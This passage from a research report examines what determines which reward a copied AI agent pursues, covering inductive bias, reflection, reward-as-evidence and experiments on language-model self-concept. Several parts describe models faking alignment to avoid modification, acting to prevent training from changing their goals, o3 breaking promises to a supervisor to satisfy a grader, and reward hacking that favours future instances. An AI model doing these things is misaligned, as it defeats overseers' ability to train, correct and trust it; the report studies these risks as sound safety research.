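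In the same work, however, a version of the model that ignored the order of the training stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full model. The order did affect preferences, but it explained a fairly small part of the variation.

### A general concept of reward

A bias towards simplicity could also favour a goal that isn't tied to any machine. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" has fewer restrictions than "follow instructions in English". OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Similarly, "get high reward" might be simpler than "get high reward on machine A" or "get high reward for this agent".

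Richard Ngo is sceptical that a network would learn a general concept of reward that is not tied to any one episode. Ngo compares such a network to a person who cares about genetic fitness without distinguishing their own from that of other species. Ngo also expects reward to be harder to learn as a goal than things the network observes directly, because reward is an abstract concept.

A network with such a general goal would have no reward of its own. After copying, it would count the rewards on both A and B and choose Z, as the lineage criterion recommends. But it would also count the rewards of unrelated agents. Suppose a fourth action, W, gave 9 to an unrelated agent on machine C and nothing on A or B. An agent following the lineage criterion would still choose Z, for a total of 8, while one with a general concept of reward would choose W.

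Ngo and colleagues also discuss goals that concern the feedback mechanism itself, such as minimising the loss variable, the measure of error that the training procedure uses to compute its updates. Such a goal is less abstract, but copying makes it ambiguous again, because it could refer to the variable on A or to whichever variable the training procedure now uses for the agent. A language model may also have learned ideas from text about what counts as itself, which could favour a broader reading.

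### How firmly does each bias decide?

| Learner | What its bias favours | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, with no representation of itself | No definition, although continued training tends towards the choices of the causal criterion | Firmly, if the agent really is a bare function |
| Ideal Bayesian with a simplicity prior | The causal criterion in a first-person language, the register criterion in a language of places | Not at all until someone chooses the language |
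| Trained neural network | The causal criterion or local signs of success, with a general concept of reward as a rival | Weakly, but more firmly against the lineage criterion |

For a trained network, the best guess is that a copy on B will work for whatever looks like reward or success on B. This guess is based on which features were available during training and on experiments with agents that had no concept of being copied. The million-to-one odds in the simplicity calculation don't support it, because they come from invented lengths in a language that already had a word for "I".

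## Is inductive bias the only thing left to fix the target?

The usual definition of bias in machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Mitchell defines bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict agreement with the examples the learner has seen. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in a survey of methods for selecting biases, but use an even broader one themselves.

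The thesis follows almost directly from Mitchell's definition of bias. The training record on machine A is equally consistent with the register, lineage and causal criteria. If the learner ends up with one of them, something other than consistency with the record made the difference, which Mitchell calls "bias". One could object that the difference might be chance, and a random seed is hardly a basis for choosing. Otherwise the thesis cannot be wrong, but it doesn't help an engineer predict what the copy on B will do.

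Let π(h) be the action the trained agent takes after a history h of actions and observations. By the end of training, data and bias have together fixed π(h) for every possible history, including those in which the agent starts up on machine B. A more substantive claim is that this also settles which reward each copy will promote, so that someone who knew the data and the bias could work it out. This could be false if something after training also matters, such as the copy's new surroundings, further learning or the agent's own reflection. It would also be false if the agent never pursued reward, or if there were no fact about what it pursues.

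### The same pointer on two machines

Vladimir Nesov's comparison with a file offset, in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, shows how an agent's surroundings could affect what it pursues. Suppose all the agent's choices serve to raise the number at position 4,096 of a status file. On A, that number is the reward. If B's status file has the same layout, an exact copy of the agent on B will work to raise B's reward. If someone has added a few lines to the top of B's file, position 4,096 might hold the fan speed instead, and the same copy will try to make the fan spin faster.

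Wei Dai had said that we need to explain why people care about themselves more than others, because our brains can't contain a description of us at birth. Nesov replied that a pointer can replace the description, as long as the agent and the individual it cares about are in the same place. A further comment describes an agent that travels in that person's backpack or works for them over the internet. Something other than being in the same place must then link the two.

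In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly conclude that the environment partly defines goals in general, so an agent's internal workings need not contain all of a goal. A mouse can be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is on the way to Venus.

The two copies have the same training data, bias and policy, but their choices promote different numbers. An agent's target is the number its choices promote, so those three things cannot settle the target by themselves. A defender of the thesis could reply that both copies have the same target, namely whatever number is at position 4,096, but their choices would still promote different numbers.

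The surroundings have this effect only because the agent learned an offset rather than a full address on machine A. Either would have fit the training data from A, so inductive bias must have determined which one the agent learned. Nesov's comparison therefore limits the thesis, because although bias determines what kind of pointer the agent has, for some kinds the surroundings determine what it points to.

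### Learning after the split

Like the model-free learner described earlier, a copy that engineers keep training on its own machine's reward should eventually come to favour that reward. REINFORCE can get it there even from a strong habit of choosing X. Suppose the copy on B picks X, which gives nothing there, 98% of the time, and picks Y (5 on B) and Z (4) 1% of the time each. Its average reward on B is 0.09. If the policy keeps one adjustable preference for each action, the average REINFORCE update changes that preference in proportion to

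$$p_a\,(r_a-\bar r)$$

where p_a is the probability of the action, r_a its reward on B, and r̄ the average reward. This comes to −0.088 for X, +0.049 for Y and +0.039 for Z. Y gains the most from the beginning, and if the updates go on for long enough, the copy will nearly always choose it.

Exploration matters here too: a copy that chose X every time would always get a return of 0, so REINFORCE would never change it.

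Local reward also wins only if the training signal is purely local. One comment on Wei Dai's post explains human selfishness by the way infants learn. An infant first forms the concept of a person, which applies to itself and to others, and then learns concern for each at different rates. How fast it learns concern for others depends on how strongly it shares the feelings it observes. Because people share those feelings only in part, they end up somewhat selfish. Engineers could build the same thing into the copy on B by training it on

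$$r_B + c\,r_A$$

where c says how much A's reward counts. Y is then worth 5 and Z is worth 4 + 4c, so continued training favours Z over Y once c is above 1/4. An agent can therefore learn to act for the whole lineage even if A's reward counts for much less than B's.

Another commenter suggests that natural selection could produce selfishness from almost any starting point. Suppose there were many agents with different decision rules, each able to spend effort on its own survival or on another's. After a few generations, most survivors would be agents that help only themselves, since small groups that help one another tend to break up when a member dies. This could not happen immediately to exact copies of one agent, because they have the same decision rule and selection requires differences.

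Later learning does not help with a frozen copy, which keeps acting after its training has stopped. It also does not help with the first choice after the split, because the copy makes that choice with the policy it brought from A. If that choice is whether to disconnect B's scoring program, there may be no later learning.

A copy might also anticipate the training and act to avoid being changed by it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. A copy on B that wanted to raise A's reward, and understood that training on B would change this, could choose Y until training ended and then return to X. During training it would appear to pursue local reward. The updates would have little to correct, since a copy that cared about B's reward would also choose Y.

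Even when later learning changes the target, it can leave other definitions tied. After a month of training on B, "the number in register A" no longer fits the copy's recent rewards, but "the number in register B" and "the signal that reaches me" fit them equally well. If engineers copy the agent again, to machine C, those two definitions will disagree. The thesis therefore applies to frozen agents and to the first choices a learning agent makes each time rival definitions begin to disagree. Continued learning limits how long any one answer lasts. This assumes that the training episodes had not already affected one another in a way that broke the tie.

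### Wei Dai's three designs

A capable agent might reflect on what it ought to care about and change its values. Wei Dai's post describes three ways to design a selfish agent, and only one of them produces values that the agent would keep after such reflection.

An agent with the *perception design*, such as AIXI, maximises something about its own perceptions. An agent with the *fixed-description design* cares about states of the world, and its goal contains a description of the agent detailed enough to identify it. The designers write this description when they create the agent, and it never changes. An agent with the *narrowing design* also cares about states of the world, but its values change as it learns. It starts by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

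The fixed-description design is modelled on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before it made any observations, and keeps to it after learning which situation it is in. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this as being "all your copies at once" until you find out which one you are.

Wei Dai objects that the other two designs are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent built that way would want to be built differently. The standard test is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 1 unit. On heads, it gives the agent 10 units, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth (10 − 1)/2, or 4.5 units. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses 1 unit and gains nothing,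 so agents of the perception and narrowing designs refuse, even though before the toss they would have wanted to be agents that pay.

Copying creates the same conflict without a predictor. In Wei Dai's example, an egoist is copied, and one copy can either keep 1 unit of pleasure or give the other copy 2. Let w be the weight the egoist gives, before the copying, to becoming the copy that chooses. Keeping the pleasure is then worth w and giving is worth 2(1 − w), so the egoist hopes that copy will give whenever w is below 2/3. At equal weights, for example, giving is worth 1 unit and keeping is worth half a unit. After the copying, the copy that chooses knows which one it is, so its w is 1 and it keeps the pleasure.

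The designs also apply to the choice between X, Y and Z. Suppose the agent, while on A, plans what the copy on B should do, giving equal weight to both future copies. The copy on B then chooses for itself.

| Design | Plan made on A before copying | Choice of a copy that knows it is on B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Z | Y |
| Fixed description, "the agent on A" | X | X |
| Fixed description, "every agent descended from this one" | Z | Z |
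| Narrowing | Z | Y |

The narrowing agent plans Z because both future copies will share all its observations so far. For the same reason, the copy on B still cares about both machines when it starts up. Once an observation shows it is on B, it stops caring about the agent on A and switches to Y.

If an agent of the perception or narrowing design can rewrite itself, it has a reason to do so before copying, so that its copy will carry out the plan. It would become something like the lineage agent in the third row. But if it doesn't reflect until an hour after copying, the copy on B will by then care only about itself. Wei Dai expects a narrowing agent to preserve its current values by becoming a fixed-description agent, so the copy would keep choosing Y permanently. The same agent, trained in the same way, can therefore end up with either target depending on when it reflects.

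Wei Dai says that, on current theories, an AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory, whereas humans appeal to something more mysterious that we call philosophy. A person whose values had narrowed might decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to undo it. Returning to the values they held just before the copying would restore the choice of Z. If they went back further, to the values they held before the first observation, they would care about everyone again and no longer be selfish. In the earlier example, they would then choose W, which gives 9 to a stranger on machine C. Wei Dai also considers keeping our apparently irrational decision theory, and does not know which option is right.

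Even when reflection helps fix the target, it has to start from the values and standards the agent already has. Training on A did not reward freezing one's values at any particular time, or undoing changes to them, so inductive bias supplied those standards too. But bias did not determine whether the agent could rewrite itself, or whether it would get the chance before or after the copying. Reflection therefore limits the thesis, but only for agents that can reflect, and a CoinRun agent cannot.

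### Agents that never wanted reward

This report has so far assumed that the agent pursues reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not, in general, want reward. In his example, a human rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. At those moments, the robot's computations are about litter, bins and how to move its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes. But pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again, and a robot that cares about litter has no reason to want that.

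In response to the suggestion that the robot might learn to think about reward early on, Turner argues that if it trains in a blue room, "this will get me reward" is no more likely to occur to it than "this will lead to the wall being blue". Selection for high reward doesn't single out reward either, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as litter in the bin.

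*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument concerned model-free methods such as REINFORCE, and Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition. Turner has also withdrawn one part of the argument, because a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

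Experiments on OpenAI's o3 count against a strong version of the view. Højmark and colleagues gave their two copies, which held opposite beliefs about the grader, a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the model had cared only about the code, or only about honesty, its behavior would not have varied so much with its belief about the grader.

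The method does not show that the model wants reward for its own sake, because it does not distinguish that from seeking approval as a means to something else.

If Turner is right about some agent, the question of what its own reward is no longer arises, so the objection doesn't answer it. But a similar question may arise about whatever the agent wants instead. If the robot trained in one building, "less litter in the world", "less litter in this building" and "less litter near me" would have fitted its training equally well. If it is then copied to a second building, it is sure to agree with its copy about which litter matters only if it has the first goal. For the other two goals, inductive bias and surroundings must again determine which litter the goal refers to.

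### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates reward from what an agent wants in another way. People expect reward to be both simple enough to serve as an inborn training signal and what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. De Font-Reaulx argues that in animals and people these are two different things. On this view, the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which the mind tries to maximise.

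The analogy is with vision, where the brain uses the signal an object produces in the retina to represent the object's distance. The representation is about the object, not the retina. Likewise, a reward signal would update what the mind represents as valuable without being the valuable thing. Someone who produces the signal artificially creates something like an optical illusion, and can discount it once they know its source. Other information can also change the estimate of value. For example, a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes the same role for reward. In its example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good.

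In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes basic value. After a history h, the agent has a degree of belief b(θ) = P(θ | h) in each possible θ, and it values a situation s at

$$V(s)=\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,V^{*}_{\theta}(s)$$

where V*_θ(s) is the value that s would have if θ were the true parameter. De Font-Reaulx states that the agent's beliefs will settle on the true θ if its model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. An agent whose basic value is healthy eating, but whose reward signal responds to sugar, would not get there.

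The main problem for an agent trained on machine A is that its evidence cannot distinguish between some hypotheses about its basic value, rather than that the evidence is misleading. One hypothesis is that this value consists in things going well for this agent, and another is that it consists in things going well for every agent descended from it. Before any copying, both predict the same signals, so the agent's relative confidence in them stays where inductive bias put it. De Font-Reaulx's view therefore also moves the question from reward to what reward is evidence of, and the thesis then holds for that instead.

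The view does affect what an uncertain copy would do. Suppose the copy on B has confidence q that the value of the whole lineage counts and confidence 1 − q that its own value does. Suppose also that the numbers on each machine are accurate evidence of how well things go there. Y is worth 5 either way. Z is worth 4 if the copy's own value counts and 8 if the lineage's does, so its expected value is 4 + 4q. The copy therefore prefers Z when q is above 1/4. An agent that was sure its goal was reward itself, and sure whose reward that meant, would have no reason to compromise in this way.

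The copy would also have no interest in tampering with either register. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not seize control of its reward signal, because doing so would only mislead it about what it wants.

### No fact of the matter

The most sceptical answer is that nothing fixes the target because there is no target to fix. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They hold that we can measure how well a model of goals fits a system, but that a different model may fit equally well.

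As part of their case, they examine a behavioural definition on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it optimises for that goal. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. A similar problem arises if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that will pull the mouse in whichever way it goes.

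A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions plus another. The copied agent raises the same problem. "The reward goes up" and "the reward goes up, and it is the reward on A" differ by one condition, which was always met during training on A.

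They say that looking inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

This experiment has little bearing on the agents on A and B. Each small network only had to sort points into two groups, which is barely a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that other classifiers might have done better. The agents on A and B also have identical weights and therefore use the same mechanism, so we can compare them even though different mechanisms can serve one goal.

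The argument about fine description is stronger, but it applies most clearly before the copying. Once the copy on B has to choose between X, Y and Z, the extra condition makes a difference. Suppose the copy knows where it is, the other agent has no decision to make, and in 100 such choices the copy picks Y 90 times, Z 8 times and X twice. An observer who assumes it wants B's reward will predict 90 of the choices correctly, and one who assumes it wants A's will predict two. The observers may agree on which assumption did better even if they disagree about what a goal is. Many finer questions would stay open, such as whether the copy wants B's reward today or in general, but they are separate from the question of which machine's reward it wants.

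Interaction between the agents makes their targets even harder to infer. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice go after the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and calculating what each would do if it wanted the cheese quickly becomes intractable. The agents on A and B can present the same problem, since a pair of Zs may come from concern for the total or, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, from self-interest. This is a reason to let only one of them choose, but not to think that they have no target.

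Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. If their position is taken as a claim about every agent, it doesn't answer whether inductive bias is the only thing left to fix the target. If no agent objectively has a target, then none is fixed by bias, surroundings, learning or reflection.

For some agents, though, the sceptical answer could be correct. A copy on B might pick X, Y and Z about equally often, or pick X when the instructions mention "the score" and Y when they mention "your score". This might well happen to an agent whose model has only the single variable for "the reward" described earlier. Training and bias would have fixed its response to every wording, and someone who knew all those responses could predict each choice. But no definition of its own reward would predict those choices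 much better than the others, so bias would not have given the agent a target, and the thesis would be false of it.

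## Does the training of language models leave the definitions tied?

The proof that the rival definitions agree assumed that nobody copies the agent during training. Developers of language models routinely break that assumption. They run many instances of the same weights at once, often several on the same prompt, and score each reply separately. Two instances that start from the same prompt are copies of one agent, with the same program and memory, but each has its own reward signal. They diverge only because sampling is partly random.

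*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that one of the company's clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a model can run commands during training or testing.

The premise "before any copying" is therefore false for language models. The definitions may still be tied, because copies separate them only if the copies' rewards sometimes favour different actions.

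### Jobs that move between machines

Language models can also move between machines during training, even in the middle of a sentence. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any task at any moment to free hardware for a more urgent one. The system logs each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it, and saves the model's working memory of the text so far, so the model can later continue from the same point. After a hardware failure, the system can rebuild the working memory from the log. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a training system that, when it loses a machine, sends each half-finished reply to another one. The new machine reads the prompt and the partial reply, then continues from there.

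This seems to count against the register criterion, which depends on one fixed memory location. Suppose the scoring programs in a training run write to 1,000 different locations, and a model's goal concerns only location 1. If the model could always predict where its score would be written, it would have a reason to answer well in about one episode in 1,000. In the others it would have no reason to, so its answers would often score lower than they could, and the updates would favour almost any goal that produced better answers.

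But a language model doesn't normally know where its score will go. If it thinks all 1,000 locations are equally likely, an action that earns r(a) raises the number in location 1 by r(a)/1,000 on average. Dividing every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which one is largest, so a model that cared only about location 1 would answer as well as one that cared about its own score. Spreading the scores over many locations rules out a fixed register as the definition of reward only if the model has some evidence of where each score goes. Moving the model to another machine might not change where its score goes, because the machine that writes the reply need not be the one that stores the score.

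The better reason to doubt the register criterion is that a model is unlikely to find a hardware address in its inputs. It could more easily learn about a software label such as "the score field in the record for this reply". But that label refers to a different number for every reply, so it works like "the score I get" rather than like a fixed location.

### Separate rewards and their sum

Parallel instances separate the causal criterion from the lineage criterion only if the instances can affect one another's rewards. Suppose N instances are running, and instance i takes action a_i. If no instance can affect another's reward, each reward depends only on that instance's own action, and the total is

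$$S=r_1(a_1)+r_2(a_2)+\dots+r_N(a_N)$$

Instance i controls one term in this sum. If it switches from action a to action a′, the total changes by

$$\Delta S=r_i(a')-r_i(a)$$

which is also the change in its own reward. The action that is best for the instance is therefore best for the total. The average is the total divided by N, so it gives the same ranking, and so does any weighted sum that gives the instance a positive weight.

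For example, suppose an instance can write a program with a 90% chance of passing its tests or one with a 60% chance, and passing earns a reward of 1. The other 999 instances expect to earn 500 between them. An instance that cares about its own reward compares 0.9 with 0.6, and one that cares about the total across all instances compares 500.9 with 500.6, so both write the first program.

The result also holds if each instance expects the others to do whatever it does. With N identical instances on the same prompt, the total is then N times r(a), which is largest for the same action as r(a). Training any number of copies in isolation from one another therefore leaves the two criteria tied, just as training a single agent does.

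The argument depends on which number counts as reward. Before updating the model, some training procedures subtract the average score of all the replies to a prompt from each reply's score. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the adjusted scores are ½, −½, −½ and ½. These add up to zero, as they would for any four scores. A model whose goal was to maximise the total of the adjusted scores would therefore have no reason to answer well, but one whose goal was to maximise its own adjusted score would. The subtraction makes the instances interact, since a higher score for one lowers the adjusted scores of the others. It would not affect a model whose goal was to maximise the original scores.

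### When one instance can help another

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which each day's agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Each day counts as an episode. Whatever the previous agent did, an agent gets 1 more by taking than by giving. But ten agents in a row receive 10 in total if they all take and 90 if they all give, since the tenth agent's gift goes to an eleventh.

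An agent should take if it follows the causal criterion, and give if it follows the lineage criterion and counts the next day's agent as its descendant. Krueger and colleagues ran a test of this kind on simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). According to Carlsmith, agents trained with basic policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, learned to take. Results were more mixed for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action. Of five such agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored all rewards from later days.

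Suppose an agent has given for a long time, receives 10 a day, and has estimates of 10 for giving and 0 for taking. One day it tries taking and receives 11, of which 10 is a gift from the day before. If it moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each reward, its estimate for taking rises only to 1.1, so it goes back to giving. After many more such trials, its estimate for taking may exceed its estimate for giving. But once the agent takes two days in a row, it receives only 1 on the second day, which lowers the estimate for taking again. The agent can therefore settle into giving most of the time. This result depends on the starting estimates, and Carlsmith thinks the experimenters set the one for taking low to produce it.

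Every update in this example used only the current day's reward, yet the agent learned to act for the benefit of its successors. Separate rewards therefore do not guarantee the behaviour that the causal criterion recommends. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and warn that changing the algorithm can reveal it. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit that developers call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. For the agents that learned to give, the incentivized episode was longer than a day.

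The definitions are tied again if the instances share a single reward. Suppose five instances write different parts of a program, and each receives the finished program's score, R. The total is 5R, so each instance maximizes both its own reward and the total by making R as large as possible. Training can separate the causal and lineage criteria when instances affect one another's rewards *and* those rewards differ.

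### One action or the whole episode

A tie can also occur within a single instance. Redwood Research compares a model that seeks reward on the episode with one that seeks the return on its current action. The first model wants the episode to go well as a whole, while the second cares only about the number that will reinforce what it is doing now. With a single reward R at the last step, T, the return on an action at step t is

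$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), every action in the episode has a return of R, so the two models are trying to maximize the same number at every step and behave identically. Since developers usually give a language model one reward at the end, Redwood Research considers it plausible that training would produce a model that seeks the return on the action.

Discounting can separate the definitions. Suppose a model can finish now for a reward of 5 or work for three more steps and receive 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return on its current action is 5 if it finishes and about 4.4 if it continues. A model that maximizes the return on its current action would finish, while one that maximizes the undiscounted reward for the episode would continue.

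Carlsmith gives a reason not to treat each word as a separate episode. The usual design of language models gives them an incentive, during training, to prepare for later words as well as to predict the next one. The unit of reward therefore depends on details of the training that the word "episode" can obscure.

Copying an agent mid-episode would make even the narrow goal ambiguous. If both copies finish the task and receive different rewards, the last action before the copying has two possible returns. The engineers would have to decide whether to reinforce that action using one of the returns or their average. An agent that had never been copied this way would have had no training that distinguished these options.

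### On-episode and beyond-episode reward

The 2026 LessWrong post that distinguishes on-episode from beyond-episode reward-seeking covers a wider range of possible selves. An on-episode reward-seeker counts only the reward on the current episode, which is close to the causal criterion. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might count the reward of every model with its weights. This resembles the lineage criterion, except that instances with the same weights are more like siblings than ancestors and descendants.

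When episodes can't affect one another, the sum argument applies and both kinds of model earn the same reward. The post's author thinks current training mostly leaves them tied, but expects interaction between episodes to become more common. Developers want models that can work together, which gives them a reason to train several instances on a shared codebase. They would probably score each part of the work separately, because this gives less noisy feedback on particular actions.

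Suppose one instance can finish its own part for a reward of 5. It could instead put some of its effort into another instance's part, which would reduce its own reward to 3 but raise the other's by 4. A beyond-episode reward-seeker would help, because the total goes up by 2. But the other instance's extra reward reinforces only that instance's actions, while the helper's actions get a return of 3 instead of 5, so training makes helping less likely. A beyond-episode reward-seeker could also lose reward by trying to influence which tasks later instances receive, since this would use up actions even if it worked.

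These drawbacks favour the on-episode version. The post's author adds that thinking about other episodes wastes time when it doesn't change what the model does. Turning a beyond-episode reward-seeker into an on-episode one might also require only a small change to the weights, since both already seek reward and differ only in how much of it they count as their own.

The main argument on the other side is that what a model learns before reinforcement learning begins could affect which definition it adopts. In pretraining text, writers usually refer to an AI by one name, as if all its instances were a single individual. Developers may then train the model to have a consistent character across conversations. If the model starts to think about reward only after this, it could initially take "my reward" to mean the reward of everything that shares its weights or its name.

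If a near-future model seeks reward, the author tentatively puts a 55% chance on it being an on-episode reward-seeker and 45% on it being a beyond-episode one. The 45% is split between models that would act to prevent training from changing their goal (25%) and models that wouldn't (20%). These estimates rest partly on a forecast that episodes will interact. If developers kept all episodes separate, the argument about helping would no longer apply, and the self-concept from pretraining would matter more.

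In a comment on a similar argument for indexical goals (goals tied to the particular instance), Meinke argues that some existing training pushes agents towards identifying with other instances of themselves. An agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are further instances of itself. On a long task, the software may also have to replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue. An agent that cared only about its current stretch of text would have little reason to write a good summary for the next one. Meinke thinks developers currently do much more of this kind of training than training that sets agents against one another.

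This is a good argument for a self that extends beyond one stretch of text, but it may not show that the self includes all the model's instances. If an agent and its sub-agents share the score for the finished task, their actions belong to the same episode under Redwood Research's definition, so helping a sub-agent is a way to seek reward on that episode. Such training would reward cooperation that follows from both the on-episode and beyond-episode versions. Whether the agent also cares about instances working on unrelated tasks depends on how it generalizes.

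Meinke also mentions mild evidence for a broader goal. In an experiment on models that learned to cheat for reward, one model had the goal of making reward easy to get for future instances of itself too. The experiment was designed to produce cheating, so it shows that a broad concept of reward can arise, but not how often it does.

### Where a model's self-concept comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, what a model means by "my reward" would depend largely on what sort of character the Assistant is.

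Pretraining could push that character in two directions. Text about AI systems often treats all instances of a model as one individual, as the LessWrong post points out. But most characters in pretraining text are human, and a human has one body and one stream of experience. The Assistant can inherit human traits from these characters. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". If the Assistant also inherited a human sense of self, it might count only the reward of its own instance.

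Some evidence suggests that post-training has a large effect on a model's self-concept. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models, which have had only pretraining, cannot. The paper concludes that any "self" such a post-trained model has is mainly the Assistant. But this ability doesn't show how many instances a model counts as itself, since every instance of the Assistant writes in much the same way.

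### Which self do models prefer?

*The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different boundary for its identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. A companion post, *Models differ in identity propensities*, describes experiments on which boundaries models prefer.

The researchers gave 15 models from six companies a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation, describing one of seven identities. They then told the model that they might switch its identity, and showed it all seven descriptions under neutral labels in random order. The model had to give a reason and then a rating for each possible switch, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). They ran ten trials for every combination of model and starting identity.

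The average rating was +0.59 for identifying with the weights and +0.58 for identifying with a character, meaning a stable pattern of dispositions. A completely reworded description of the weights identity also got +0.58, so the models were responding more to its meaning than its wording. Membership in a research collaboration got −0.81. A self-contradictory version of the weights identity, in which each instance was both fully the model and a completely separate entity, got −1.72.

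A second experiment compared six coherent identity boundaries in 13 models: the instance, the weights, all instances running at once, the lineage of model versions, the character, and the model with its tools and memory. When the starting prompt only named the model and called it an AI assistant, 11 of the 13 models rated the character most attractive. Its average rating was 4.1 out of 5, and the single instance was the least attractive.

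The starting prompt could change these preferences. When it gave the models one of the six identities, they chose to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials on average, depending on the identity. Models that began as an instance rated that identity 4.95, and models that began with the character identity rated theirs 4.96. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception, because it never preferred to be the collective of all running instances, even when its prompt gave it that identity. Across models, the attractiveness of the identity on offer accounted for 22% to 55% of the variation in ratings, and the effects of the starting identity accounted for 15% to 55%.

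A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, found that models generally preferred coherent identities even when they never saw the coherent and contradictory versions side by side. In one exception, a contradictory version of the character identity did better than the coherent collective identity.

The preference for character doesn't pick out one of the four definitions of reward. All instances of a model have roughly the same character, so a model that identified with it might add up all their rewards, as under the lineage criterion. It might even include the rewards of a later model that developers had trained to have the same character. But it could also think of each instance as a separate individual who happens to have that character, and the ratings don't distinguish these possibilities.

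### What changes when a model learns a new "I"

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models that an identical deployment existed elsewhere, with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the responses were yes.

This counts against the idea that language models start out regarding every deployment of their weights as themselves. But some of the models had already had post-training, so the narrow answer may not come from pretraining. A model might also care about another deployment's reward without regarding that deployment as itself, just as parents care about their children.

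Hao and Ho then trained separate versions of each model on different meanings of "I", using 1,200 short questions and answers for each meaning. In one version, "I" meant the model's weights, and in another it meant a single running process. The researchers removed any statement of a preference, intention or value judgment from the answers. After this training, the weights versions said that the identical deployment was them in 70% of responses, and the running-process versions in none.

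The training also affected the models' choices. In one test, engineers were preparing a second deployment and could carry over only some features of the first. The weights versions ranked the exact parameter values first 74 percentage points more often than the original models did. In another test, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical deployment. The original models approved in 47% of the responses that reached a decision, and the weights versions in 74%. When the substitute came from an unrelated model series, the weights versions approved only 18% of the time.

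These choices are about what should continue to exist, and no model had to choose between its own reward and another instance's. But if the effect extended to reward, a few thousand sentences about what "I" means could determine whether the copy on B chose Y for itself or Z for both machines. The engineers might not need to retrain the copy, since models usually preferred whichever of the six identities their system prompt described.

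## What tests or training episodes could tell the definitions apart?

To learn which definition of reward a copied agent follows, engineers can test it in situations where the best action depends on the definition. To influence which definition it follows, they can add training episodes that contain such situations. Research on goal misgeneralization has produced a theory of which episodes to add and how many.

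### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that train in many versions of one environment, called levels. In a maze game, a level is one arrangement of the walls, the mouse's starting position and the cheese. The designers want the agent to pursue a true goal, R, but a proxy goal, R̃, often favours the same actions. V^R(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, as measured by R.

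A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

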